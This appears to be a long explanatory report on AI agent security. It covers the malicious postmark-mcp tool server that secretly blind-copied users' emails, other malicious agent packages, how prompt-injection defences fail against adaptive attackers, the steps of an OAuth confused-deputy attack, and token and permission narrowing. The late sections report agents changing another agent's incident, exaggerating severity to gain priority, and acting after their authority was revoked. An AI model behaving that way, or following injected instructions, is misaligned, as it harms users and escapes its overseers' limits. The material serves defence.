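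The postmark-mcp package appeared on npm on 15 September 2025 and let agents send email through Postmark, a company that sends email for other companies' applications. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, says the package's author copied the code of Postmark's official tool server from GitHub. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16. From that version on, it secretly added a blind-copy (BCC) recipient to outgoing messages.

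Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* includes the code, so a reader can trace one message. The model calls the `sendEmail` tool with a recipient, a subject, the text and any attachments. The tool has no BCC field for the model to fill in. The server adds the attacker's address as a BCC recipient and sends the request to Postmark with the user's token. Postmark delivers the message to both addresses. The server then returns a confirmation that names only the intended recipient.

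The user had authorised the agent to send the message, but not to add the extra recipient. Postmark accepted the request because the token was valid and BCC is an ordinary email feature. Koi says the package copied every email, but in the code Snyk examined, a second tool for sending messages from templates did not add the hidden recipient.

If an administrator had run this server in a container with an allowlist that permitted only Postmark's API, the attacker would still have received the copies. The server did not need to contact the attacker's domain, because Postmark's own systems delivered the mail there. Snyk advises affected users to block outgoing connections to that domain, but this would not stop the copies for the same reason. Its advice to search the email logs for the attacker's address is more useful.

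The server can download attachments from web addresses that the model supplies, but such a strict allowlist would also block downloads from any address outside Postmark.

The container would still protect the user's other files from the server. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that the usual installation commands run the server with the user's full permissions.

As with the altered shopping tool described earlier, checking the model's call or asking a person to approve it would not have revealed the hidden recipient, because the server added it afterwards. An effective check would have to compare the recipients in the server's finished request with those in the model's call. Anthropic's new proxy is in the right position to do this, because it examines requests as they leave the virtual machine. Postmark could also enforce a list of permitted recipients, though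 that would be inconvenient for users who often write to new people.

### How many emails did postmark-mcp copy?

Koi says users downloaded the package 1,500 times every week, while The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads. Both can be true because the package was on npm for only about ten days, and its author had deleted it by 25 September. If Koi's weekly figure is right, almost all the downloads came in a single week.

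Koi also guesses at the number of victims. It assumes that 20% of a week's downloads were in active use, treats each of these as a separate organisation and supposes that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

- 1,500 × 0.2 = 300 organisations
- 300 × 10 = 3,000 emails a day at the low end
- 300 × 50 = 15,000 emails a day at the high end

Only the download count, 1,643, comes from data. It is a poor measure of victims because one developer may download a package several times, automated systems download packages too, and some of the downloads were probably of the clean versions. Postmark confirms that the package was stealing users' emails, but neither Postmark nor Koi gives a confirmed number of victims or stolen messages.

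The package may also have earned less trust than Koi and Postmark suggest. Koi says the tool worked flawlessly for 15 versions and became part of developers' daily work, and Postmark says the attacker built trust over those 15 versions. But according to Snyk and The Hacker News, the first version appeared on 15 September and the malicious one on 17 September. The author therefore released all the clean versions in about two days, which is too short for a version history to be good evidence of reliability.

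### Pinning versions and reading the code

Pinning a package means continuing to use one exact release instead of downloading the latest. A user who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the hidden recipient. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes running the latest version automatically as common practice, so many users may not have pinned it.

Pinning protects only people who chose a safe version before the attack. The clean releases were the newest for about two days, and the malicious ones for about eight. Anyone who first installed the package during those eight days and pinned the current version would have pinned one with the hidden recipient. npm cannot remove installed copies, so these users had to uninstall the package themselves even after it was deleted from npm. Snyk also advised them to replace their Postmark tokens.

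A pin should also identify the package's exact contents. The package information that Snyk reproduces for version 1.0.18 lists the version as 1.0.14, and the server's code lists it as 1.0.0. A user who relied on either number could have mistaken a malicious release for a clean one.

Reading the code could have worked better. Snyk found that the only notable change between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 was the line with the attacker's address, so a reviewer comparing the two would have had a good chance of spotting it. A new user with nothing to compare would have had to read the whole file, in which Koi found the address on line 231. The package also relied on five others, any of which could have contained malicious code.

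Someone has to repeat this review for every server and every update. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* notes that non-technical users install tool servers without reviewing their code. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports 67,057 servers collected from five registries in the summer of 2025, possibly with some overlap between them.

The easiest effective check was to look for the package in Postmark's documentation. Postmark had never published its tool server on npm, so a careful user could have learned that the package was unofficial without reading any code.

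Users can pin and review only software that runs on their own machines. Anthropic notes that the operator of a remote tool server can change the server's behaviour at any time after the user has approved it. For servers outside its reviewed directory, Anthropic recommends testing with fake data first. With postmark-mcp, such a test would have exposed the hidden recipient only if the tester had checked Postmark's record of the sent message, because the server's own confirmation omitted that recipient.

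### Malicious packages for agents in 2026

Attackers have continued to publish malicious software for agents, and a network allowlist would have stopped some of it. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package that imitated the name of an official MCP server for the Postgres database and sent the computer's host name to an outside address. An allowlist could have blocked this only if it already applied during installation, because the malicious code ran as soon as npm installed the package, before anyone had started the server in a sandbox.

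KIberblick's *Gefälschter Accelerator kapert Agenten über npm* (2026) reports on a fake start-up programme for cryptocurrency companies that distributed an altered coding agent. Of the agent's 1,363 files, 1,351 were identical to the original. The changes redirected the agent's requests from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, to the attackers' server. These requests included prompts, tool results and any file the agent read. An allowlist containing OpenRouter but not the attackers' server would have blocked them.

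Pinning would have helped users of a memory plugin for the agent OpenClaw. According to SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*, an attacker released three malicious versions in September 2026 from an account that had previously published legitimate ones. Unlike postmark-mcp, this was the project's real package, so checking that it was official would not have raised suspicion. The security company Socket, which analysed the malware, advised users to pin the last safe version and block the domain that the malware contacted. A strict allowlist would already have blocked that domain.

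Attackers have also published copies of existing agent skills and later added code to the copies that steals credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but this figure, like the one for postmark-mcp, does not show how many people lost data.

In a campaign that researchers disclosed in February 2026, malware added a malicious MCP server to the settings of coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor without asking the user. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes at least 19 packages in the campaign, some with names resembling those of popular AI tools. The server offered three harmless-looking tools whose descriptions or other text contained injected instructions to collect SSH keys and cloud credentials.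 Reviewing MCP servers before installation would not have caught this one, because the user never chose to install it. A file sandbox around the assistant could have blocked its access to the keys.

The malware in that campaign could also send data out through GitHub's API, which many developers' allowlists have to permit. A simpler package used the same channel to steal files from Claude users. Xakep's *Создатель вредоносного npm-пакета случайно слил собственные данные* (2026) reports that the package searched the directory where Claude keeps uploaded files and results, then copied the contents to a GitHub repository. It logged in with a token found on the victim's system or, failing that, one the attacker had included in the code. Researchers used the attacker's token to trace the stolen data. Users had downloaded the package 676 times, but the researchers could not determine how many had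 installed it.

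## Will models that resist injected instructions make the problem go away?

Invariant's GitHub leak and the Claude Cowork leak both began when a model followed instructions in an outsider's text. A model that ignored those instructions would have carried on with the user's task, and the broad token or loose allowlist would have done no harm. If models reliably ignored such instructions, giving agents broad access would be much safer.

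The model is also well placed to judge whether a tool call serves the user, because it can interpret the user's request. The agent application has both the request and the call, but ordinary software cannot interpret a request written in English. The best models have become hard to mislead. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against a browser agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in any of 129 test scenarios.

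Most of the evidence suggests that resistant models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Successful injections have become rarer, but persistent attackers still find some that work, and a single success can be enough to misuse all the access the token grants. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection. Some misuse also involves no injection.

### Training, marking and detection

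One defence is to collect injections that work and train the model to continue with the user's task despite them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes doing this with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that generates injections for training.

Another defense is to mark the text so that the model can tell the user's words from an outsider's. Microsoft uses a version called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Developers can also add a detector, usually a smaller model that blocks text it classifies as unsafe.

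Blocking a flagged email may deprive the agent of information it needs. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which an agent protected by the detector PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks while under attack. Models trained to resist injections can develop a similar fault and abandon the task whenever the data looks suspicious.

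Training on more attacks does not always help either. In the same study, researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working injections and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three new attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other copy failed on 11.

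That is a small sample, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the study's four set-ups. The researchers think the attack tools found a few tricks and kept rewording them. The researchers built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

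### Attackers who adapt

That gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can be much larger. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against users trying to extract forbidden content. In their main automated attack on agents, a program scored each injection by how well it worked, and a language model rewrote the most promising ones. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

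| Defence | Method | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Above 90% for each |
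| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Several of these defences had earlier looked strong against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had failed as little as 1% of the time, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Human competitors were even more successful than the program, collectively succeeding every time on a selected subset of scenarios and defences where the program succeeded 69% of the time.

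The tests favoured the attacker. The program had plenty of computing power and received a detector's confidence score when attacking it. Someone who posts a hostile issue on GitHub gets no such feedback from the victim's agent, although they could practise on their own copy of the same product first. Nasr and colleagues defend giving the attacker these advantages as standard in security research, which aims to find out whether a defence holds rather than how much effort it takes to break. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

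### Low-cost models and flagships

How often an agent follows an injection also depends on which model the organisation pays for. In the preprint that introduced the list of verified accounts, Mellafe Zuvic summarises tests of 27 models against injections that presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. The 12 low-cost models attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603, and the 15 flagships at 0.189. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, while the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a flagship, was 0.000.

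The test harness blocks real network traffic, so these attempts are not breaches. The source is a single-author preprint that gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. But the gap is large enough to matter to an organisation that uses a cheap model to sort thousands of emails, because published results for flagship models may be a poor guide to its own risk.

A score of zero also depends on the attack. In separate runs Mellafe Zuvic reports, the small model Gemma 3 12B never followed a crude injection, but it attempted the same kind of action 57.1% of the time when the injection presented that action as part of the task. Gemini's 0.000 therefore shows that it resisted the injections in this sweep, but an attacker who adapted to it might succeed.

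### System cards and independent tests in 2026

Many recent results rely on work by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the company ran, sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

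Unlike most real outsiders, participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn to trigger it, and in most scenarios the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened. The target actions resembled the agent's normal work. In one scenario, participants had to make an agent that was checking email mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. No sandbox or token would normally prevent that, because an email assistant needs permission to change messages.

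OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its competitions. The estimated chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test represents an attacker who reuses proven injections without rewriting them for the new model.

OpenAI also tested Astra against GPT-Red. The share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one-eighteenth as many succeeded. But OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, so the model may have learned to resist this attacker better than others.

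Opus 5 has a lower published figure than Astra. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The same comparison puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's system card puts it at 27.0%. The two tests must have differed in some way, so the 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra are not directly comparable.

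Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker of its own results. In one test, attackers hid instructions in the content a model processed. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that they succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. iAfrica places Anthropic's models "close behind" Google's on this test but gives no separate figure for Claude Opus 5.5, which the tracker also covers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

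A different test can still reveal weaknesses in the leading models. PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, which uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. As a security company, PromptArmor has an interest in showing that models are vulnerable. It also claims to have the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. That conflicts with Gray Swan's 2.5%, but the two companies agree that the model is not immune.

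How often attacks succeed also depends on the software around the model and the type of task. According to VentureBeat, 31.5% of attempts to hijack Anthropic's browser agent succeeded with Claude Opus 4.8 when the company's extra safeguards were off, and 0.5% when they were on. A developer who builds an agent on the same model without those safeguards should expect a rate closer to 31.5%. VentureBeat also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface.

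### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, this gives 3.0% after 15 attempts, 18.1% after 100 and 86.5% after 1,000. Here n counts only the hostile texts the agent reads. An agent that reads a private calendar may meet none, while one that reads every issue in a popular public project could meet many.

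This formula can be compared with several published test results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier on Security.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
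| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Above 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, and the error is largest for long series of attempts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack always works in 5 scenarios out of 100 and never works in the other 95. The average success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 100 attempts in each scenario, but the formula gives 99.4% for 100 attempts. Whenever success rates differ between scenarios, putting their average into the formula overstates the result for repeated attempts.

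Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, so p rises. An injection that works on one person's agent may also work on many other people's. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that transferred across 21 of their 41 scenarios and several families of models.

If 10,000 agents each read a hostile message and the average success rate is 0.2%, the expected number of hijacked agents is 20, whether or not the successes are independent. Independence affects only how the successes are spread across campaigns. There might be about 20 in most campaigns if they are independent, or none in most campaigns and thousands in a few if they are strongly correlated.

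Better resistance makes attacks succeed less often, but it doesn't reduce the damage a successful attack can do. If a company responds to a tenfold drop in p by giving its agent access to ten times as much valuable data, its expected loss stays about the same. David C's design advice therefore applies even to a model with a very low p.

### What if a model never followed an injection?

Even if p were zero, an agent could misunderstand its user. OpenAI tested Astra on simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. When the model had no instructions about when to ask for approval, 3.4% of its runs had unintended outcomes, such as data leaks and unauthorised transactions.

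A malicious tool server would also remain dangerous. In the postmark-mcp case, the model had no injected instruction to resist, because the server's own code added the hidden recipient after the model called the tool.

Tests of prompt injection do not measure the risk from a malicious tool. Mellafe Zuvic assumes an attacker who controls content but cannot alter the tools, and participants in Gray Swan's competition controlled only part of one email, file or web page. An agent using postmark-mcp would have scored perfectly on a test that examined only the model's calls. A resistant model could ignore hostile text returned by such a server, but it could not control what the server did with the user's token, which depends partly on what the token permits.

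## How much does a narrower access token prevent?

A remote service checks each access token on its own servers, so the token's limits still apply even when an outsider has misled the model or the tool server is malicious. In the issue-sorting example, a narrow token can stop the agent from deleting a repository or reading private code, but not from posting a false comment on a public issue, because the GitHub permission the agent needs to add labels also allows comments.

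### Four limits on a token

An access token can limit:

- which resources its holder can use, such as one repository out of ten;
- which operations the holder can perform on them, such as reading but not writing;
- how long the token works; and
- which service should accept it.

GitHub's two kinds of personal access token differ in which repositories they cover, what they permit and how long they last. GitHub (2022) explains that a classic token works for every repository and organisation its owner can access, and may never expire. Its `repo` scope covers all the data in the owner's private repositories. A fine-grained token expires and works only for selected repositories. The owner sets each of more than 50 permissions to "no access", "read" or "read and write". For example, a developer could create a token that can read issues but not code.

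The fourth limit matters when one sign-in system issues tokens for several services, such as a company's calendar and payroll. If the payroll service did not check which service a token was for, somebody who stole a calendar token could try it there.

Some developers still need classic tokens. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, developers cannot yet use a fine-grained token to contribute to a public repository where they are not a member, or to work in several organisations at once. GitHub says it is working to close these gaps. Until then, an agent that helps with other people's open-source projects may need a classic token, which grants broader access.

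### Three tokens for sorting issues

Suppose again that a developer owns one public and one private repository and asks an agent to label the public issues, one of which contains a prompt injection. The developer could give the agent one of three tokens:

- a broad token, which is a classic token with the `repo` and `delete_repo` scopes;
- an issues token, which is a fine-grained token that can read and write issues in the public repository; or
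- a read-only token, which is a fine-grained token that can read code and issues in both repositories.

| Attempt | Broad token | Issues token | Read-only token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the public issues, as the developer asked | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Delete a repository | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Publish private code | Allowed | Refused, because the token cannot read the code | The token can read the code, but GitHub's documentation says it cannot publish it |
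| Post a false comment on a public issue | Allowed | Allowed | Refused, according to the documentation |

*Fine-grained repository permissions*, a third-party list, lists deletion under the "Administration" permission for fine-grained tokens. Neither of the fine-grained tokens here has that permission. A misled agent could still try to delete the repository, but GitHub would reject the request.

The issues token protects the private code only if the agent has no other way to read it. If another tool could open a copy of the code on the developer's laptop, the agent could paste it into a public comment. The container in the earlier example would prevent this because it holds none of the laptop's files.

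A read-only token may still allow some writes. In *Fine-grained PAT with "read-only" Issues permissions can still create issues*, a thread on GitHub's community forum, a user reports opening an issue in an organisation's public repository with a token that had only read access to issues. GitHub's documentation says this requires write access. Another user claims to have reproduced the result and says such a token can also post comments. This second user suggests that GitHub doesn't apply the token's limit because anyone may open an issue in a public repository. GitHub did not confirm the behaviour in the thread.

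If the reports are right, a misled agent with the read-only token could copy a private file into a new public issue. Even if they are wrong, the agent could read the file and send it out through another tool, such as email. Limiting the token to the public repository would prevent both leaks.

A false comment is harder to prevent. An injection might lead the agent to write, under the developer's name, that a security flaw is harmless. None of GitHub's three permission levels allows adding labels without also allowing comments, so any token that lets the agent do its labeling job also lets it post the false comment.

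The developer could instead give the agent a read-only token and have it propose labels for a person or another program to apply. GitHub uses a similar arrangement in its Agentic Workflows, which run agents as part of a project's automation. The agent has read-only permissions by default, and a separate job creates the issues and comments the agent proposes. This adds a job to each run but keeps write permissions away from the agent. But a misled agent can still propose a false comment if the developer has enabled comments.

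### How can an attacker reuse a user's consent?

Some tool servers that use OAuth have the sign-in flaw that the MCP documentation calls a "confused deputy". In OAuth, after the user approves an application, the authorization server (which issues tokens) sends the application a temporary code, and the application exchanges the code for a token. The authorization server recognises each application by its client ID.

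Some tool servers are proxies that connect many agent applications to one outside service. The outside service may know the proxy by a single client ID, whichever application is using it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit this:

1. The user signs in through the proxy with an honest application. The outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser to record that the user approved the proxy.
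2. The attacker registers a different application with the proxy and sends the user a link that starts a new sign-in.
3. The user clicks the link. The outside service finds the cookie, recognises the proxy's client ID and skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy sends its own code to the attacker's application, which exchanges it for a token. The attacker can now use the outside service as that user.

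This resembles Hardy's compiler story. The proxy has authority because the user approved it, and the attacker gets the proxy to use that authority for an application the user never approved. The attack does not involve a language model, so a model that resists injections would not prevent it.

To fix this, the proxy has to ask the user about each new application before contacting the outside service. Its consent page must name the application, list the permissions it requests and show the address that will receive the code. The proxy must also record which applications each user has approved.

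The attack works only if applications can register themselves with the proxy automatically. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecates automatic registration, but proxies can keep it for compatibility. Its replacement identifies an application by a web address where the developer publishes details about it. That shows who controls the address but not which program on the user's computer will receive the code, so a malicious local program can still impersonate a well-known application.

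### What the MCP specification requires

The current MCP specification came out on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, so the specification's rules affect many products. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* and *Authorization Security Considerations* (both 2026) set out the main requirements for tokens and consent.

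| Requirement | Who must follow it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Name the intended tool server when requesting a token | The agent application | A token that several servers would accept |
| Reject tokens issued for any other service | The tool server | Reuse of a token that an attacker obtained elsewhere |
| Use a separate token to call an outside service | The tool server | An outside service accepting a token meant for the tool server |
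| Ask the user to approve each self-registered application | A proxy with one shared client ID | Reuse of the user's earlier consent |

The first requirement comes from RFC 8707, an internet standard that adds a `resource` field to OAuth requests. The application puts the tool server's address there, and the authorization server can then issue a token that works only for that tool server. The application must send the field even if the authorization server doesn't support it, in which case the field doesn't restrict the token.

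The third requirement bans what the documentation calls token passthrough, in which a tool server forwards the application's token to an outside service. Passthrough can bypass controls on the tool server, such as request limits. It also makes incidents harder to investigate, because a request may be logged under the wrong program at the outside service.

These requirements have a large gap because authorization is optional in MCP, and Model Context Protocol tells developers not to apply the authorization specification to local servers that communicate with the application through standard input and output. It says these servers should take their credentials from their environment instead. GitHub's server in the earlier container example gets its token this way, so a developer can give it a broad classic token without breaking any of the rules above.

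### The right token for the wrong request

Suppose a remote tool server for GitHub follows every rule. The user approves the application, which obtains a token for that tool server only. The tool server checks the token and uses a separate one to call GitHub. The agent then reads an injected instruction, copies a private file and publishes it in the public repository.

None of the MCP rules would prevent this leak. They ensure that an approved application presents the right token to the right service, but the misled agent is part of that application and is calling the service the user chose. Model Context Protocol lists it as a common mistake for a server to rely solely on a token's permissions, with no authorization logic of its own.

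To keep tokens narrow, the specification says that an application should start with a few low-risk permissions and request more when the server refuses an operation. This could expose an attack, since an agent that needed permission to delete a repository would have to ask the user. But when the application requests a new permission, it should also request those it had before, so that earlier operations keep working. In a long session, the token can therefore come to allow much more than the current step needs.

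Applications can also request too many permissions at the start. Under the specification, an application should request every permission the server lists as supported if the server doesn't specify which ones an operation needs. The stated reason is that a general-purpose application can't judge which permissions matter, while the user can decide on the consent screen. That is a lot to ask of a user, and according to the same documentation, people abandon requests for too many permissions.

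Repeated permission requests also tire users. In *OAuth Scope Aggregation*, a draft standard, Jia and Peng (2026) propose that an agent work out the minimum permissions for a whole workflow and request them together, which would reduce the number of consent screens. However, the proposal relies on the agent to calculate that minimum, so it would be safest if the agent did so before reading any outside text.

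### Does it help if permissions expire?

The MCP documentation recommends short-lived tokens to reduce the damage from leaks. A token that expires after an hour is useless to a thief who finds it in an old log. But Invariant's agent needed only a few tool calls to publish private data, and it could have made them before almost any usable token expired. Many applications also receive a refresh token, which they can exchange for a new access token without asking the user again.

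Expiry gives more protection if it depends on the task instead of the clock. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, a system that grants a coding agent access for one part of a task and then withdraws it. In the paper's example, the agent must add a timeout setting to one file and pass it on to a second file. It starts with access to the first file, a test file and a testing program. When it needs the second file, it can request access under an existing rule. Once that part of the task is complete, PORTICO refuses further use of the second file. The agent cannot create new rules, so it could not use such a request to open unrelated files.

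An agent might still have a permission it no longer needs, and checking every call against its current permissions would not by itself stop the agent from using that permission. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore treats authorising each call and limiting a permission's lifetime as different properties.

Revoking a permission does not undo its earlier use. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking access to a data source blocks future reads but leaves the agent with whatever it has already read. Revoking a token also does not cancel a request the agent has already sent. If a purchase times out, revocation can block a second attempt, but it does not reveal whether the first one went through.

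The survey also shows how narrow permissions can combine to allow more than a task permits. Suppose a task allows one purchase, and the main agent passes the task to two other agents, each with permission to buy one item. Both can stay within their own limits and still buy two items in total. To prevent this, the system has to keep a shared count, and check it and reserve an item in a single step.

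Agents do not always stop when they lose permission. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tests what they do when their authority changes during a task. When the researchers gave a GPT model a tool for checking its current authority, it used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. With a Gemma model, a direct notice of the change reduced unauthorised completions from 34 to 10. Both measures are useful, but they depend on the model's cooperation. A service that refuses revoked tokens blocks their use whether or not the model has noticed the change.

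### Can permissions match each task?

If an agent's permissions covered only what its current task required, P would be close to D. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) uses the same two sets and argues that this is "not achievable in real systems". Organisations grant permissions by role and rarely change them, but they assign work by task, and the tasks may change every hour. An account for building software might be able to cancel any job in a project, even if the agent's ticket covers only one pipeline (a sequence of jobs). Kanchi says no organisation rewrites its access policies for each ticket, and that people close the gap through process and review instead.

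The administrative burden is real, but Kanchi asserts that it is insurmountable and does not test the claim. The paper also excludes agents that are tightly sandboxed for each task.

Kanchi's own experiment suggests that software can do some of the work. Two agents running the same model each had to resolve a security incident before a deadline. Their role let each agent change either incident, but a written record assigned each agent only one. They competed for a limited resource, and nobody injected instructions. The table shows in how many of 40 runs an agent changed the other's incident, with and without a program that refused actions on resources not assigned to the caller.

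| Model | Runs without the check | Runs with the check |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 3 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The zeros are expected, because the program blocked exactly the actions that Kanchi counted as violations. The reduction in harm is better evidence. In 15 runs with Sonnet 4.5 without the check, one agent's interference made the other miss a deadline it could have met. This never happened with the check. Both agents finished their work in all 40 runs with the check, compared with 16 without it.

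Kanchi emphasises that the role's permissions stayed broad throughout, but in practice the check limited each agent to a narrower set. This worked because the experiment had a clear, machine-readable record of who owned what. An organisation with such a record could also use it to issue narrower tokens. But most requests to an agent arrive as ordinary sentences, so something has to infer the permissions from the words.

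### Deriving permissions from a request

MiniScope, a framework from 2025, calculates permissions for agents that call tools. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it starts from the hierarchy of OAuth permissions, in which a broad permission can include narrower ones. It then scores the possible choices and uses an optimisation method to select among them.

A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. For example, an agent could record an issue's priority by adding a label, which requires write access to issues, or by editing a list in a file, which requires write access to code. Neither permission includes the other, so the hierarchy does not determine which one to grant, and somebody has to judge which would do less harm if an attacker misused it.

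Surapani and colleagues discuss PAuth, which divides a request in ordinary language into parts and derives permissions for each. They warn that the division can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests for too much access. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) addresses manipulation with CapScope, a system that sets a ceiling on a coding agent's permissions before the agent sees any repository text or tool output. The agent can later propose permissions for a sub-agent, but only within that ceiling.

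Limiting access this way works well when the request itself names the files. For the earlier task of fixing a bug described in an issue, a tight limit may block the repair, while a loose one lets an injection in the issue do more harm.

*DelegateGuard*, the system that ties capabilities to a purpose, lets an agent narrow a capability before passing it on but never widen it. In tests, it blocked all ten violations that a fixed allowlist had permitted. It also stopped every attacker's action that two open models proposed after an injection, while letting the agents complete all their legitimate tasks. The paper says narrowing capabilities is not enough by itself where outsiders can observe the output. Outsiders can read a public GitHub comment, so a deployer would also need to check what the comment contained.

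*SkillScope* found excess privilege in 6,590 of 68,312 real skills, or about 9.6%. Its restrictions reduced excess actions in testing by 88.56% while legitimate tasks still succeeded. *SkillScope* restricts the steps in a skill's instructions and code, so these figures do not show how well narrower tokens would work.

A token can also be limited to one task and one use. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested such tokens together with a separate policy check in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. In their system, one agent approved actions and another carried them out. They replaced the approving agent with a compromised program that forged approvals. Without protection, the system carried out every unsafe task. With both the tokens and the policy check, it carried out none, although the approvals were still false.

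The researchers then gave the attacker the secret key used to sign the tokens. The tokens alone provided no protection, while the policy check alone still blocked every unsafe task. Safin and colleagues conclude that a signature proves where a token came from but not that the action is allowed. The test used one model and 60 tasks, and the same group wrote the policy and the tasks, so the perfect result mainly shows that the check enforced the policy it was given.

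Surapani and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such systems. They recommend measuring false refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. Those measurements would also help settle the dispute with Kanchi, because a large organisation would struggle to keep using a system that blocked every attack but constantly interrupted legitimate work.

An agent can still misuse permissions that exactly match its task. In Kanchi's experiment, each agent's assigned work included setting the severity of its own incident, but agents sometimes exaggerated the severity to gain priority over the other agent. In one run that used a different check, where a model reviewed each action, the exaggeration caused the other agent to miss its deadline.

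## Can a check on every tool call stop misuse?

A token's permissions cover kinds of operation, such as issuing refunds, but usually not the values in each request. Per-call authorization decides outside the model whether to allow each tool call, based on its actual arguments, so it can refuse a payment to an attacker and let the same tool pay a supplier. It works well when someone can list the acceptable values beforehand, but less well when the agent learns the right payee during the task, writes free text, or does harm through several calls that are each acceptable on their own.

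### Offering a tool and authorising a call

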